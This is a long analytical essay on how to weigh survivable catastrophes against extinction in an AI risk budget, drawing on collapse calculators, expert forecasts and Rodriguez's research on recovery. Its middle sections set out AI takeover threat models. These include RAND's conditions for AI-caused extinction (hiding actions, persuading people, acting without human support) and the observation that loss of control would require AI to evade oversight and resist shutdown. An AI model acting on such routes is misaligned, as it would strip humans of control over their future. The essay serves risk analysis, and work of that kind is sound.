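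Most of Arepo's 0.56 weight for a preindustrial collapse comes from the assumption that a rebuilt civilisation would be less likely than ours to survive its own dangerous technology. Arepo gives a preindustrial civilisation an 85% chance of industrialising and an industrial one a 98% chance of regaining dangerous modern technology, so survivors have an 83% chance of getting back to roughly where we are. Once there, in the future perils state, they have an estimated 13% chance of moving straight to the multiplanetary state, compared with our 46%, and a 64% chance of collapsing again. If their prospects were as good as ours are now, the weight would be only about 0.17.

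The weight depends heavily on the inputs. Arepo's more detailed calculator gives a preindustrial collapse a weight of 0.44 in a pessimistic scenario and 0.17 in an optimistic one. Estimates by David Denkenberger, co-founder of ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after global catastrophes, give 0.27. Arepo also collected other people's inputs for the simple calculator, and these imply weights from 0.02 to 0.96. The highest comes from off-the-cuff inputs by a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, which put the chance of a good future at 42% for our civilisation and about 3% for a rebuilt one.

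Arepo acknowledges that the inputs are guesses and that nobody should take any single result too seriously. The argument for the calculators is that people make the same guesses anyway. A donor who funds only work against extinction assumes that this work reduces the risk to the long-term future more per dollar than preventing lesser catastrophes would. Writing the assumptions down at least lets other people dispute a particular number. This is a good argument for using the calculators to find out which assumptions matter, but not a good reason to put a figure such as 0.56 into a regulation.

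The calculators also estimate only whether humanity reaches the stars, not how good life there would be, so they would miss the harm if a disaster left survivors with worse values. Arepo's formula compares the chance of success given a catastrophe with the chance given no catastrophe. As in Secret Lock-in, this could mix the damage a disaster does with the evidence it provides about the world. The first version also doesn't model advanced AI separately, which Arepo expects to lead quickly to extinction, to lasting security, or to a world much like ours with a powerful new tool.

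### Going through the dangerous period twice

Arepo's 2025 essay uses a simpler model to explain why a collapse might be so harmful even if people rebuild. Suppose a civilisation with modern weapons faces a constant yearly risk *r* of destroying itself and needs *N* more years to settle other star systems. Its chance of surviving that long is (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>. If *r* is 0.3% and the dangerous period lasts 155 years, of which we have survived 80, then *N* is about 75 and our chance of success is 80%.

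After a collapse, the survivors' descendants would have to go through the whole 155 years, including their own equivalent of the Cold War. Their chance of surviving that period would be about 63%, so the collapse would have a weight of 0.21 even if they were certain to regain modern technology and found it no harder than we did. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, the weight would be about 0.08.

Arepo expects the survivors to find it harder, because each civilisation uses up the resources that are easiest to reach. If this depletion made the dangerous period last 1.4 times as long, the chance of success would fall to 52% and the weight would rise to 0.35. If it made the period last four times as long, the chance would be 16% and the weight about 0.8. Arepo considers it extremely hard to estimate how much depletion would slow the survivors. The model assumes the same yearly risk for both civilisations,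 although people who had learned about an earlier collapse might be more careful, or more violent.

Arepo accepts that the argument is irrelevant if artificial general intelligence arrives in not much more than a decade, drives humanity extinct if it goes wrong, and solves all our other problems if it goes well. Other catastrophes would then have little time to happen before it arrived, and would not happen afterwards. This is a strong reply to worries about depletion over the next century or two, but a weaker one to worries about the pandemic in the example budget, which AI would help cause during that same decade. If the pandemic caused a collapse, the survivors' descendants might have to develop advanced AI themselves, under conditions that could be better or worse than ours.

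Vasco Grilo, a forum writer who commented on the calculators and whose inputs gave the weight of 0.02, raises the most radical objection. He thinks extinction from anything except advanced AI is so unlikely that it hardly matters. In notes on Greaves's paper, he puts the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war at about six in a trillion, and from terrorism at about four in a quadrillion. He also considers a permanent collapse very unlikely, because it would take enormous losses of people and infrastructure, and a pandemic does not directly destroy infrastructure.

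Grilo even doubts that human extinction from causes other than AI would usually be an existential catastrophe, since another intelligent species might evolve. He assumes that this would take 132 million years on average after an event like the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs, and that the Earth will remain habitable for another billion years. On those assumptions, the chance that no such species ever appears is *e*<sup>−1000/132</sup>, or about 0.05%. Arepo replied that advanced intelligence might have been an evolutionary accident that would never happen again. The weakest point in Grilo's calculation does seem to be its assumption that intelligence evolves at a steady average rate, since as far as anyone knows it has evolved only once on Earth.

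Arepo was also sceptical of precise probabilities for events people know almost nothing about. But Grilo's general view does not depend on exact figures. If he is roughly right, the pandemic's effect on the long-run future is close to zero. He suggests judging efforts to prevent such disasters by ordinary measures such as lives saved per dollar, perhaps with more weight on each life when the population is smaller. A budget that followed this advice would still count the harm the pandemic does to its victims.

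### Converting the example budget

Suppose the pandemic in the example budget would have a 10% chance (another invented figure) of pushing the world back to a preindustrial state, and would otherwise do no lasting harm. Using Arepo's 0.56 for the collapse, the pandemic's severity weight is 0.10 × 0.56 = 0.056. Its 5% chance of happening is then as bad as a 0.28% chance of extinction.

If one point stands for a 1% chance of extinction, the pandemic entry is worth 0.28 points. The takeover entry is worth 1 point, since a permanent takeover destroys about as much of humanity's future as extinction. The budget totals 1.28 points, compared with 1 if only existential failures counted and 6 if both disasters counted equally. If the budget had a separate entry for permanent collapse, the assessor would have to avoid counting the same loss twice.

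The total now reflects changes that existential-only counting leaves out. If safeguards cut the chance of the pandemic to 0.1%, its entry falls to less than 0.01 points. If careless releases raise the chance to 20%, the entry rises to 1.12 points and exceeds the takeover entry. The company that could reduce takeover risk from 1% to 0.9% by raising the chance of a pandemic from 5% to 20% would increase its total from 1.28 to 2.02 points, so the change would no longer count as an improvement.

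The two entries are equal when the pandemic's weight is 0.20, because 5% × 0.20 = 1%. With Arepo's figure for the collapse, the pandemic would need about a 36% chance of causing a collapse to reach that weight. If the chance is only 10%, the pandemic cannot equal the takeover through collapse alone, because even a collapse as bad as extinction would give it a weight of 0.1 and an entry of 0.5 points. The inputs Arepo collected would put the entry between 0.01 and 0.48 points, so in this example the long-run damage from a collapse might justify a small entry or a substantial one, but not one as large as the takeover's.

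The assumption that nine in ten pandemics do no lasting harm may be too optimistic. In Arepo's pessimistic scenario, even the Covid pandemic has a weight of about 0.003 because it temporarily set back progress, though Arepo calls this calculation very naive. The conversion also counts only effects on humanity's long-run prospects, so the 0.28 points exclude the harm of the 25 million expected deaths themselves.

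### Beckstead's dual focus

Beckstead made essentially the same calculation in words in the 2015 GiveWell post. He distinguished "level 1" events, which kill hundreds of millions of people, from "level 2" events, which wipe out humanity. The pandemic in the example budget is a level 1 event.

Beckstead disagreed with those who would concentrate almost entirely on preventing extinction, and argued for a "dual focus" on extinction and lesser catastrophes. He thought that, with the possible exception of AI, disasters that kill hundreds of millions are much more likely than disasters that kill everyone. He also thought civilisation might never fully recover from them, although he considered recovery significantly more likely than not. Multiplying their higher probability by the chance of a failed recovery, he guessed that the total risk they pose to humanity's future was in "the same rough ballpark"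 as the risk from extinction events.

He did not put numbers on this guess, but it could hold even if the chance of a failed recovery is quite small, as long as the lesser disasters are much more common than extinction. If level 1 events are 20 times as likely as extinction and one in 20 permanently ruins humanity's prospects, the two risks are equal. If they are 100 times as likely, one in 100 is enough.

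Beckstead doubted that recovery is certain mainly because we know so little about it. Scientific and social progress over the last few centuries has no historical parallel, scholars disagree about what caused it, and modern civilisation has never experienced a disaster on this scale. He compared humanity to someone who looks after a sapling without knowing how trees work, and so could not be confident that it would still become a great redwood if it survived losing 40% of its branches. This is a reason not to set the weight at zero, but it doesn't give a figure, and a sceptic could reasonably choose one well below Beckstead's.

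He was least sure that the argument applied to AI, where he thought extinction might be about as likely as a lesser catastrophe. If the two were equally likely, the lesser catastrophe would have to be as bad as extinction to contribute as much risk.

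## Whether AI disasters tend to be survivable or total

Beckstead's dual focus depends on survivable disasters being much more likely than existential ones, and he wavered on whether this is true for AI. In the GiveWell post, he says that deliberate misuse of advanced AI is arguably more likely than extinction caused by a powerful system with misaligned values (ones that conflict with human interests), but he then allows that the two might be about equally likely.

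### Why AI might be an exception

Muehlhauser uses the example of bunkers to explain why people might not survive an AI disaster. People in a bunker may be able to wait out a virus or a nuclear winter, because neither can plan. A superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, could find them and act against any who threatened its goals.

This reasoning applies to people whom the system correctly sees as threats. The system might leave a remote village alone, but Shulman's comment on the post suggests that sparing it would not save humanity's prospects. He distinguished human extinction from the end of technological civilisation, and thought an AI catastrophe was substantially more likely to cause the first, presumably because AI systems could keep a civilisation going without us. A pandemic would tend to leave people alive but damage the civilisation they depend on. On Shulman's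 account, most of the long-run loss would come from an AI civilisation that was much less valuable than another might have been, or that also failed to survive.

Even billions of survivors might have no way to regain control after a permanent AI takeover, whereas people can rebuild after a pandemic because nothing else has taken over the planet.

### Disasters that need no takeover

Many AI disasters would not involve a takeover. *Here's how AI could kill us all*, by the journalist Herb Scribner (2026), divides experts' worries into two broad types, that people will use very powerful AI as a weapon or that they will lose control of it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that the spread of AI systems skilled in hacking and virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe.

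One reason to doubt this is that making a biological weapon takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up in a laboratory and find hard to write down. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that rely on this obstacle may create a false sense of security. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The example shows that a determined person can do difficult technical work, though an explosive doesn't spread from one victim to the next.

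AI could also contribute to an unintended war. Hendrycks and colleagues think that destabilising advances could raise the odds of conflict between great powers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* describes AI systems entering military decision-making and affecting nuclear stability. A false warning or a bad recommendation might escalate a crisis, even if no AI system was trying to gain power.

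A takeover attempt could also fail, as in case (c). A 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, gives some idea of what success would require. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of three hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample. They asked whether an AI system could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change, and left aside whether it would want to.

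They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone, even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably be almost 100% lethal, but the AI system would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave habitable places near the poles, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic that people produce every year, might leave none.

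Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system could cause human extinction only if it adopted extinction as a goal, controlled the physical systems involved, persuaded people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and kept operating without human support after society began to collapse. A system that met three of these four conditions might still kill an enormous number of people before failing. Vermeer adds that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, which is a good reason to expect military accidents, and most misuse, to leave survivors.

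The study is much less reassuring about an AI takeover. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these risks, replies that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of its nine million inhabitants. Once an AI system had control, it could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. The Dutch regained their freedom five years later, but they had allies outside the occupied territory, which a world under AI control would not have.

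The Observatory also objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI system would limit itself to three methods. One commenter replied that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow scope and that critics should offer a concrete alternative. RAND may be right about those methods, but its conclusion concerns only immediate extinction. A budget that counts existential failures also has to cover takeovers that kill almost no one.

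### How the ratio changes as AI improves

As AI systems grow stronger, takeover attempts that would once have failed may begin to succeed. Suppose, as an invented example, that over some period there is a 5% chance of a survivable misuse disaster and a 2% chance that an AI system tries to take over. Suppose also that every failed attempt causes a survivable disaster. If an attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of a takeover is 0.02% and the chance of a survivable disaster is almost 7%, or about 350 times as high. If an attempt has a 50% chance of success, the figures are 1% and 6%. At 90%, they are 1.8% and 5.2%, so a survivable disaster is only about three times as likely as a takeover.

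The ratio might not fall this far, because stronger systems would also be more useful to terrorists and hostile states. If the chance of a misuse disaster had risen to 20% by the time takeover attempts were 90% likely to succeed, survivable disasters would still be about 11 times as likely as takeovers. Better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks would lower the ratio again.

According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Scribner cites, current systems cannot make humanity lose control. To do that, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, among other things. If that is right, survivable disasters should make up most of the immediate risk. But a ten-year budget also has to cover the systems companies build in the later years, when survivable disasters could make up a quite different share of the risk.

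### Forecasts of mass death and extinction

Most published estimates give the probability of the worst outcomes but not of disasters humanity would survive, so they cannot show which is more likely. Scribner notes that when people in the field quote a "p(doom)", their probability of an AI catastrophe, some mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 respondents for the probability of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

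The Forecasting Research Institute asked about both kinds of disaster in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. The institute defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. Rose Hadshar reports the median forecasts in a post written with the institute, and each ratio is one median divided by the other.

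| Forecasters | By | AI catastrophe | AI extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 100 |
| Superforecasters | 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 24 |
| Superforecasters | 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 |
| AI experts | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 18 |
| AI experts | 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 4.5 |
| AI experts | 2100 | 12% | 3% | 4 |

Both groups expected an AI catastrophe to be several times as likely as extinction from AI, and both expected the ratio to fall over time. The superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100 give much higher ratios for other dangers: about 54 for nuclear weapons and about 150 for biological risks.

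The catastrophe figures include extinction, so the chance of a survivable catastrophe has to be found by subtraction. Subtracting the median extinction forecast from the median catastrophe forecast gives roughly a 1.75% chance of a survivable AI catastrophe by 2100 for the superforecasters and 9% for the experts. To do as much expected damage as extinction, survivable catastrophes would need an average severity weight of about 0.22 using the superforecasters' figures and 0.33 using the experts'. The same calculation for nuclear weapons gives only about 0.02. Beckstead's argument therefore works much more easily for nuclear war than for AI over the whole century.

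Someone who accepts the superforecasters' or experts' forecasts has more reason to include survivable AI disasters in a budget for the next few years than in one for the century. For the period to 2030, survivable AI catastrophes would count for as much as extinction if their average weight were only 0.01 of extinction's on the superforecasters' figures, or 0.06 on the experts'.

It is hard to know how far to trust the forecasts because nobody can check the long-range ones for decades. The institute therefore rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure had a ratio of about 21 by 2100, while the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, had a ratio of 12.5. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either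 side's views.

In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 short-range forecasts that it could resolve by mid-2025. It found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both had underestimated AI progress. If the ratio falls as AI improves, it may therefore fall earlier than the 2022 forecasts imply.

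The tournament's definitions also leave out a good deal of both existential and survivable risk. A takeover that left most people alive would count as neither a catastrophe nor an extinction. Suppose the experts had also given a 6% chance (an invented figure) to permanent takeovers of this kind. Their estimate of existential risk would then have been 9%, the same as their estimate for a survivable catastrophe, which would fit Beckstead's suspicion that the two are comparably likely. The pandemic in case (b) would not count as a catastrophe either, because it kills about 6% of humanity and the threshold is 10%.

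*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the newest survey of AI-caused mass death, uses the same 10% threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert gives such a catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress by 2030 is rapid, with AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute's summary gives no matching forecast for extinction, so it can't be used to update the 2022 ratios directly.

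Respondents to the same survey rated smaller disasters as much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. But fifty deaths are far too few for a sub-existential catastrophe, so these figures don't estimate the chance of one.

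In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a threshold for catastrophic harm closer in scale to the pandemic in the example budget. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. If governments and organisations continued as they were, the experts on average gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities, which could act through misuse, misalignment or accident. Scribner reports a corresponding figure of 21% for the deliberate use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks. The two categories overlap, so adding the figures would double-count some of the risk.

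In this study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to something like democracy. An expert who expected a very expensive cyberattack could therefore give a high percentage without expecting many deaths. The survey suggests that experts find survivable disasters fairly likely, but these answers cannot replace a forecast of deaths. Saeri and colleagues say that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

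In the *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) on the website Metaculus, forecasters estimate how likely an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, is to reduce the human population by at least 95%. The estimate was 30% in November 2025, which would leave about seven in ten AI catastrophes short of that level. About a year earlier it was 65%, compared with 8% for biological catastrophes and 5% for nuclear ones. Both AI estimates are well above the biological and nuclear ones, but the exact figure deserves little confidence because the change from 65% to 30% reverses whether most AI catastrophes would be near-extinctions.

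People who disagree strongly about the risk of extinction from AI may agree more about the risk of serious harm in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports forecasts from 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. When the question covered the next thousand years and included major falls in population or very low well-being, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The longer period explains some of the agreement. Even so, someone who doubts that AI will cause extinction cannot assume that an AI risk budget would have little harm to count.

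### What past disasters can tell us

History provides rough evidence about survivable disasters. The GiveWell post lists four events that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade or less.

| Event | Estimated deaths | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1350 | 75–200 million | 17–45% |
| First World War | 15–65 million | 1–4% |
| 1918 influenza pandemic | 50–100 million | 3–5% |
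| Second World War | 40–85 million | 2–4% |

Four such events in about 680 years is one every 170 years, or a chance of roughly 6% per decade. Counting only from 1900 gives three in about 126 years, or roughly 21% per decade. Beckstead did not claim the list was complete, so the longer-run rate may be too low. The rate since 1900 may overstate how often separate disasters occur, because the First World War arguably caused or worsened both the influenza pandemic and the Second World War, as a commenter on the post pointed out.

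Only the Black Death killed a larger share of humanity than the pandemic in case (b) would. It is also the only event on the list that exceeds the tournament's 10% threshold. One such event in 680 years implies about an 11% chance of another between 2022 and 2100, close to the 9% that the superforecasters gave for a catastrophe from all causes. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but a rate based on one event is very uncertain.

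These rates describe a world without advanced AI. They show that wars and pandemics can kill tens of millions of people even without it, so anyone estimating the risk from misuse should ask how much AI adds to existing dangers. The rates cannot measure that addition, and they are even less informative about extinction, because nobody would survive to record it.

Muehlhauser's exception concerns an opponent that wants to eliminate everyone and can adapt its plans to find them. None of the four disasters involved such an opponent. Plague and influenza are caused by pathogens, which cannot plan, and the armies in the world wars mostly wanted their enemies to surrender.

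Other comparisons include such opponents, but they give very different answers. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects reference classes, which are sets of past events that might resemble the arrival of superhuman AI. Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and bioterrorism, suggest an average extinction risk of about 0.005% over fifty years. The effects of newly intelligent species on other species, including the large animals that died out after humans arrived, suggest about 6.7%, more than a thousand times as much. Past inventions suggest between 0.6% and 6.3%, but because none has caused human extinction, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption.

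Taking these classes together, Freitas-Groff arrives at average estimates of about 0.03 to 4% for human extinction from superhuman AI by 2070, and about 16 to 26% for AI control over humans' current resources. He thinks existential risk lies somewhere between the two ranges, because extinction leaves out permanent disempowerment, while AI control of resources might in some cases improve humanity's prospects. He presents the figures as starting points that people should adjust after considering the arguments about AI itself. In the example budget, past pandemics can provide a similar starting point for the pandemic entry, but the takeover entry has no comparable historical record.

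## Whether humanity would survive and recover from a collapse

The Black Death killed a larger share of humanity than the pandemic in case (b) would, yet the survivors' descendants built the modern world. That precedent is encouraging, but those survivors kept their farms, towns and governments. If an AI-assisted disaster shut down food, water and power systems worldwide for months, survivors would have much more to rebuild.

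Whether the survivors of a collapse would "recover" depends on the definition. Arepo complains that writers rarely give one, and proposes that a civilisation has recovered once it regains technology powerful enough to cause its own collapse. A worldwide tyranny with nuclear weapons would meet this definition. It is clearer to ask separately whether the survivors would avoid extinction, whether their descendants would regain industry, and whether a rebuilt civilisation would have prospects as good as ours.

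To recover fully, survivors of a collapse must avoid extinction, regain industry, and then have prospects as good as ours. Suppose, with invented figures, that they have a 99% chance of avoiding extinction, a 90% chance of regaining industry if they do, and an 80% chance of then having prospects as good as ours. Multiplying these gives the chance of a full recovery, 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 71%. Almost all of the shortfall comes from the chances of failing to regain industry or of having worse prospects afterward, although the most detailed research concerns extinction.

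### Surviving the first generation

Much of that research is by Luisa Rodriguez, with funding from the Forethought Foundation. Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, defines a collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems at the same time for more than six months. These systems include industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government. She judged how likely each of three hypothetical disasters was to lead to extinction within about a generation.

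| Share killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate, as in a pandemic | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, after a war that also involved biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors (99.999% to 99.9999% of people killed), before she considers damage to infrastructure or the climate.

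Rodriguez is optimistic partly because survivors could live on leftover supplies at first. Shops, warehouses and grain stores would still hold food, and people would have matches, tools, medicines and books. She calls this time the grace period, a term from *The Knowledge*, Lewis Dartnell's book about how to rebuild technology after a disaster. It would last longer if fewer people survived. She estimates that leftover supplies would support billions of people for several months to a year, and a few hundred million for perhaps a decade. With 800,000 survivors, food would spoil before they could eat it all.

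These estimates are very rough, as Rodriguez acknowledges. In a later interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she estimated that the world's stored grain would last only a week or two if half the population survived and shared it. Her written estimate leaves out livestock, and a commenter on the study pointed out that the world's cattle, sheep, pigs and goats could supply hundreds of billions of daily rations. Two hundred billion would feed four billion people for 50 days. The grace period for a large surviving population could therefore be much shorter or somewhat longer than she first estimated.

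Having time to learn would help survivors only if they could learn the skills they needed. Rodriguez looked at groups of European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. More than 100 men on the Franklin expedition, for example, died in the Arctic because they did not know how the Inuit hunted. But she found almost all the techniques that such explorers had lacked in a popular survival handbook. Between one and two billion people also already live by subsistence farming. If half of them died and only a tenth of the rest could carry on farming, at least 50 million people who knew how to grow food would remain.

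She expects a violent struggle over supplies in the meantime. If the 50% disaster did cause a collapse, which she doubts, she guesses that the four billion survivors would fall to between 10 and 100 million before the fighting subsided. Many of a disaster's deaths could therefore come after the event, and a forecast that counted only direct deaths would then be far too low.

The commenter who mentioned livestock strongly disagreed with this guess. They argued that if half the population died, the stored food per person would double, and the survivors would need to run only the best half of the farms, oil wells and power plants. Agriculture and energy together make up about 15% of the world economy, and much of that goes on luxuries, so there would be plenty of spare workers. The commenter added that neither the Black Death nor smallpox in the Americas reduced the food each survivor could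 produce.

Another commenter replied that in a pandemic on course to kill half the population, people who run water plants and power stations might stay at home to avoid infection. The commenter's own research suggested that soldiers could not replace them. This is a more serious worry for case (b) than the number of deaths, because a disease that killed 6% of people might frighten away a far larger share of the workforce, at least until people knew how to protect themselves.

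Modern systems might also fail together because they depend on one another. Rodriguez cites an experiment in which participants ran simulated power companies that each supplied ten cities. Companies that could transfer spare electricity between cities saved money in ordinary times, but they were 35 times as likely as the others to suffer a failure in all ten cities at once. The simulation had unusual rules, so the figure does not apply to real grids, but the experiment shows how sharing can turn many small failures into one large one.

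### How few people could repopulate the Earth

Rodriguez estimates that the minimum viable population, the smallest group with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, is 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of men and women. A smaller group would suffer more inherited disease but might still survive. She gives the example of the world's ten million Ashkenazi Jews, who descend from about 350 people alive 600 to 800 years ago.

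Genetics is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. Her turning point of 8,000 to 80,000 survivors is well above the genetic minimum because a few thousand people could fail to grow food, or die in a drought or an epidemic. Vermeer's RAND team thought a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. The two estimates are compatible if "could" means only that recovery is possible, since a population large enough to recover may still be more likely to die out.

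The survivors might also be too scattered. If 800,000 people lived in 80,000 bands of ten, every band would be far below the minimum. Rodriguez calculates that a band would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire, a small English county, to find another one. She assumes that the bands are spread evenly over the land, no seas or mountains separate them, and they want to meet. People who feared infection might avoid strangers for years, but she finds it very hard to believe that thousands of groups would all do so for a generation, given how much they would gain from working together.

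### Whether scattered groups would fail together

If survivors lived in many separate groups, humanity would die out only if every group did. If there are *n* groups and each independently has a probability *p* of dying out, the probability of extinction is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

Rodriguez applies this to eight million survivors and assumes, very pessimistically, that each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the survivors form 800 groups of 10,000, the chance of extinction is 0.99<sup>800</sup>, or about 1 in 3,000. If they form 80 groups of 100,000, it rises to 0.99<sup>80</sup>, or 45%, because there are fewer groups that might survive. But a 99% failure rate is much harder to believe for a group of 100,000, since it would mean that almost nobody in a population the size of a small city found a way to live.

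She repeats the calculation for the 800,000 survivors of her worst case, divided into eighty groups of 10,000. If each group has a 99% chance of failing, the chance of extinction is again 45%. She considers 90% the highest reasonable figure for groups of that size, which reduces the chance of extinction to about 1 in 5,000. Lowering the guess for each group by nine percentage points therefore makes the estimated chance of extinction roughly 2,000 times smaller.

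The assumption that the groups are independent matters even more. Suppose all the danger to the 800 groups comes from a single cause, such as a change in the climate, with a 99% chance of killing every group and a 1% chance of killing none. Each group still has a 99% chance of dying out, but the chance of extinction is now 99% instead of 1 in 3,000. Even if the groups are independent except for a 5% chance (an invented figure) that something kills them all, the chance of extinction is just over 5%, more than 150 times as high as for fully independent groups.

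Rodriguez acknowledges this and says any correlation between groups will make her figures too low. She thinks it is reasonable to assume independence for most disasters because their effects vary so much from place to place. In models of a war between the United States and Russia, for example, temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but by 5 to 10°C in the Southern, so farming might remain possible in Australia and New Zealand. Droughts, storms and local epidemics affect one region at a time. But all the survivors would live through the same nuclear winter, and they might all be traumatised and distrustful.

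A persistent pathogen would be a worse threat to independence. If a disease stayed in wild animals, or infected people for months before they showed symptoms, it could reach one group after another instead of dying out with its first victims. Small groups would also need to meet other people to stay above the minimum viable population, and each meeting could spread the disease.

A hostile AI that hunted for survivors, as Muehlhauser warned, could deliberately make the groups die out together. One commenter on Rodriguez's study thought most of the extinction risk from war came from a future conflict with millions of nuclear weapons, many kinds of biological weapon, and billions of drones that hunted survivors, even in bunkers. Even a large number of scattered groups would offer little protection against that. Rodriguez's results are therefore more relevant to a pandemic, or to a takeover attempt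 that has fully ended, than to a successful takeover.

Rodriguez describes the study as a first step. She spent two to three hours on whether radiation could cause extinction and about an hour on whether 800,000 people could survive natural disasters, which is little time for such large questions. But in a comment on *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, Haydn Belfield discusses his own chapter on collapse and also concludes that a collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction. The main argument also does not need precise figures. Humanity would die out only if every group failed, and people have survived with simple tools in almost every climate on Earth.

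### Whether industry would return

Rodriguez examined technological stagnation in a companion draft, written in 2019 and 2020 and published in 2022 with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. She imagines survivors losing both industry and farming, so that their descendants have to repeat the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

Farming looks like the easier step. Several societies invented it independently after the last ice age, when the climate became warmer and more stable. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a collection of interviews on surviving disasters, Ord says that civilisation also arose independently more than five times, so he finds it hard to believe that it would have only a 10% chance of coming back.

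The Industrial Revolution happened only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, so nobody can tell how much luck it took. It may have required a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. But it may have happened only once because trade already connected most of the world, and other countries could copy Britain before they had time to industrialise independently. Some historians think the Roman Empire and Song dynasty China came close to industrialising.

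Rodriguez estimates that a farming society would take about 10,000 years on average to industrialise, if Britain did so about when one should have expected. The average rises to about 90,000 years if Britain was so lucky that only one in ten reruns of history would have been as quick. She then estimates how much faster the survivors' descendants would industrialise, given what we would leave behind.

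| What survivors would inherit | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Tools and scrap, but fewer natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge in books and machines | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Together, these factors multiply to make recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast. That shortens the 10,000 years to between 100 and 3,700, and the 90,000 years to between 1,000 and 33,000. Most of the speedup comes from institutions and values, the factor she is least sure about. If they made no difference, recovery would be about 0.5 to 9 times as fast, and even her more hopeful case would take between 1,100 and 18,000 years. Institutions such as property rights and the scientific method can last for centuries, but they might not survive several generations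 of hunting and gathering.

Knowledge could disappear too. People in the Torres Islands in the Pacific lost the ability to build seagoing canoes, and Europeans mostly lost the Roman art of making concrete, although the Pantheon was still standing. Most learners end up worse at a skill than their teacher, so a skill that only a few people learn can decline with each generation. Rodriguez points to books as a safeguard. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and about 80,000 of them are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books can explain germ theory or crop rotation well enough, but they are a poor substitute for an experienced surgeon or metalworker.

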